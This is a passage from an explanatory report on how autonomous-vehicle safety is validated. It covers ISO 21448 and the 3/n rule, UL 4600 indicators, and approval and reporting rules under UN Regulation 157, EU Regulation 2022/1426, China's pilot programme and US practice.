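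Under ISO 21448, a developer might decide to accept one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles. By the 3/n rule, its validation target would be 30 million miles without such a crash, or an equivalent combination of simulation and driving. A competitor that accepts one per million miles could follow the same steps and need only a tenth as much evidence. An auditor can check whether each developer has justified its choice, but the standard does not determine which rate is right.

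The indicators in UL 4600 are better than crash statistics for finding false assumptions in a safety case early. If the safety case assumes that the car detects closed lanes in all but one of 10,000 cases, the company can count the failures, including those without a crash. Two failures in the first 1,000 closures would be strong evidence against the assumption, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce two or more less than 0.5% of the time. The company can then restrict the cars before anyone is hurt, but only if it can notice closures that the cars missed.

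### What the law requires

Binding rules differ mainly in whether a company has to show that its cars are safe enough before they go on the road. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, requires approval first. The system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. For situations that nobody foresaw, the regulation relies on the manufacturer to monitor incidents on the road, correct gaps in safety and report critical events to the authorities. The UN's later work on a general regulation for automated driving systems uses a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service.

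The European Union has regulated fully automated vehicles since 2022 under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers must set criteria for the remaining risk, show that they meet them, and report safety-relevant events after approval. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of a criterion. By the 3/n rule, confirming this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 mph, that is 600 million miles, about twice what Waymo has driven. In practice, manufacturers have to rely mostly on simulation and argument to show that they meet such a criterion.

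In China, a pilot programme that began in November 2023 allows selected automated cars on public roads. Manufacturers must address the safety of the intended functionality as well as ordinary faults, monitor the cars in use and report accidents.

The United States does not require federal approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, which contain no general test of how a car handles unfamiliar situations. Once the cars are on the road, NHTSA depends on crash reports, investigations and recalls, while states such as California issue permits and can withdraw them. Since June 2025 the federal reporting threshold for property damage has been closer to that of ordinary police reports, which should make comparisons easier. But no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect it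 by month, place and type of operation. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included miles with a human supervisor. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a driverless crash rate from it.
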